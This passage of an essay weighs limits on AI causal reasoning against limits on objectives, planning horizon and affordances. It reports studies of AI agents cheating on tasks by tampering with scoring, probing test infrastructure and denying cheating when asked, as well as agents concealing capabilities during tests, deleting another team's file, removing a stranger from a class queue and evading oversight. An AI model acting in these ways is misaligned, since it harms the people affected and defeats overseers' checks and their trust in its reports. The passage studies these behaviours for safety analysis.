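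Multiple-choice tests are also flawed, because a model can answer some questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the public biology test they started from, compared with 25% for guessing among the four answers. They discarded every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. A developer who set a maximum score on a test with such shortcuts might stop training because the model had learned the shortcuts rather than the subject.

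Interactive tests are better in this respect, because a player has to discover the rules by acting. ARC-AGI-3 is one, though it does not isolate causal reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on this test with the standard setup and 100% with the adapted one, so if OpenAI had set a ceiling at 80%, whether the model exceeded it would have depended on the setup. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, warn that capable agents may also recognise a test and conceal what they can do.

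AI companies already use capability levels in their safety policies, but these levels trigger safeguards rather than limit what a model can do. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) includes two levels relevant to manipulation and planning. A model reaches the "harmful manipulation" level, which Google calls exploratory, if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably lead to severe harm.

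The other level concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when its instrumental reasoning lets it discover and use details of its own situation and get around basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, based on the model's tendencies as well as its abilities. If necessary, it adds measures such as monitoring the model's written reasoning during high-risk internal work.

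Neither level stops Google from training a more capable model. The framework requires deployment safeguards before an external release and, for the stealth level, before high-risk internal use. It doesn't require them for further development, though Google must consider the security of the model's weights adequate. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

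Google's manipulation level has one advantage over a test of causal reasoning in that it refers to the model's effects on people. A chatbot that had learned from users' ratings to mislead them, without learning why this worked, would reach the level if the effects were large enough, even if it scored badly on the causal test.

### What ignorance costs

Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a general limit on causal reasoning strict enough to prevent flexible manipulation would also make a system fail more often when conditions change. A harbour master who keeps trusting a jammed barometer loses little, but a similar mistake would be much more serious in a system that sets drug doses or runs a power grid.

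Limiting causal reasoning would also weaken some safety measures. A guardrail has to predict an action's effects before it can block the action, and path-specific objectives require a causal model of whatever they are meant to protect. Similarly, a chatbot has to understand how confidence tricks work to warn a user who is caught in one.

Some evidence suggests that ignorance of bad behaviour can also make a model easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which developers filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data and later trained the models to behave safely. The resulting models were sometimes less resistant to certain attacks than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers who ran those studies suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

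Removing a narrow subject seems to do much less damage to a model's other abilities. The biology filter had little effect on tests of general knowledge, reading comprehension and everyday physical reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues caution that discarding so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect. Those tests also don't measure how well a model performs when conditions change, where the theorem predicts a loss.

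### Capability and disposition

Proponents of limiting causal reasoning assume that a system becomes more dangerous as its abilities grow. But recent tests of cheating suggest that systems with similar abilities can behave very differently.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Its results include how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, given for each of 20 models as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was using.

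OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Cheating does not simply increase with capability, since Astra is one of the strongest models in the world and Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's faster, cheaper line. Rates also differed between versions from the same company, with 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5.

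These figures show that a highly capable model can cheat rarely on a given test and that a less capable one can cheat often. They don't show that disposition matters more than causal knowledge, because nobody measured the models' causal knowledge or held it constant. The models also differ in many other ways. A stronger model may cheat less because it can do the work honestly, or because it is better at recognising a test. The estimates are also imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

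Another test gave much higher rates. CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, leaves tempting shortcuts in each task, such as a file that contains the answers. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports September results ranging from 48.2% for an earlier version of Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. One Anthropic model cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and in 100% of knowledge-work tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports later results, in which Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11% and Grok had 78%. A single cheating rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave elsewhere, and cheating on a task is only loosely related to manipulating people.

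An experiment that changes only a model's instructions gives better evidence, since what the model has learned stays the same. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises with three different prompts. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with one that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. But cheating increased in four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes a case where instructions hardly helped. The cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt, stayed at 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and rose to 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended.

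A model's disposition can change a great deal while its knowledge stays fixed, though a prompt is an unreliable way to change it. The UK's AI Security Institute attributes cheating largely to how developers train a model, including how they train it to behave well, and not to capability alone. The institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Constantin (2026) notes in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked. This makes a bad disposition hard to detect, which is a reason not to rely on disposition alone.

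### Ceilings and other limits

The recommender shows how a causal ceiling compares with limits on a system's objective, planning horizon or affordances.

| Limit | What the recommender does | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal ceiling: no knowledge of how posts affect opinions | Shows the neutral post only until its click counts favour the polarising one | Trial and error or outside text supplies the missing knowledge |
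| Objective: total clicks, with opinion held at its value under the neutral post | Shows the neutral post (1.14 against 1.04) | Training produces a different objective, or harm occurs as a side effect |
| Planning horizon: today's clicks only | Shows the neutral post (0.60 against 0.50) | The company keeps whichever version earns more clicks in the long run |
| Affordances: no access to polarising posts | Shows the neutral post whatever it knows or wants | Somebody fails to recognise a post as polarising |

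The causal ceiling is the least precise of the four limits because it makes causal knowledge unavailable for any purpose. A recommender that knows which posts polarise people could also use that knowledge to avoid recommending those posts or to warn an editor. The other three limits leave the knowledge available and block one way of using it.

Limits on affordances also have the advantage of not depending on what a system knows or wants. Lu and Bengio describe an AI agent whose user asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system never checked who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. A simple permissions check would have prevented this, whereas removing the agent's knowledge of booking systems would have made it useless for booking classes.

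But affordances are hard to limit completely. Lu and Bengio also describe security tests in which agents gained access to real organisations' systems because a configuration error had connected the test machines to the internet. They recommend several layers of protection, including supervision by a predictor such as the Scientist AI, tight control over tools and permissions, and monitoring that can interrupt an agent.

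### The best case for a ceiling

The other limits are weakest when a developer releases a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model toward a new objective, connect it to new tools, lengthen its planning horizon and remove its guardrails. Adding knowledge that the model never acquired is harder. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and substantial expert help to assemble good material for restoring what a filter removed.

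Uncertainty about which goals a model has learned is another reason to limit its causal knowledge. If a model lacks the knowledge a harmful plan requires and cannot obtain it, the plan will probably fail whatever the model's goal is. This argument is strongest for specialised systems that work without search tools and whose tasks have little to do with the subject being withheld.

Even an imperfect limit on causal reasoning may be worthwhile as one defence among several. If it stopped half of the harmful attempts that got past every other safeguard, it would halve the remaining risk. But the defences may fail together. A search tool gives a model both the missing information and a way to act, so mistakenly granting access to one could defeat a knowledge filter and a limit on affordances at once. Developers of closed models have more control over access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that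 these developers could keep sensitive knowledge out of the model and let only trusted users connect it to a database that contains it.

These arguments support removing specific, dangerous knowledge when doing so has few drawbacks. They give little support to limiting general causal reasoning, which would be hard to measure, would make systems less reliable and would remove knowledge that safeguards need. Persuasion lies between the two cases. Researchers could study it by training two models, one of them without text on persuasion techniques, and comparing how far each can change people's minds. They would need to repeat the comparison with search tools and after the models had practised on real conversations, since the missing knowledge would be easiest to recover under those conditions.
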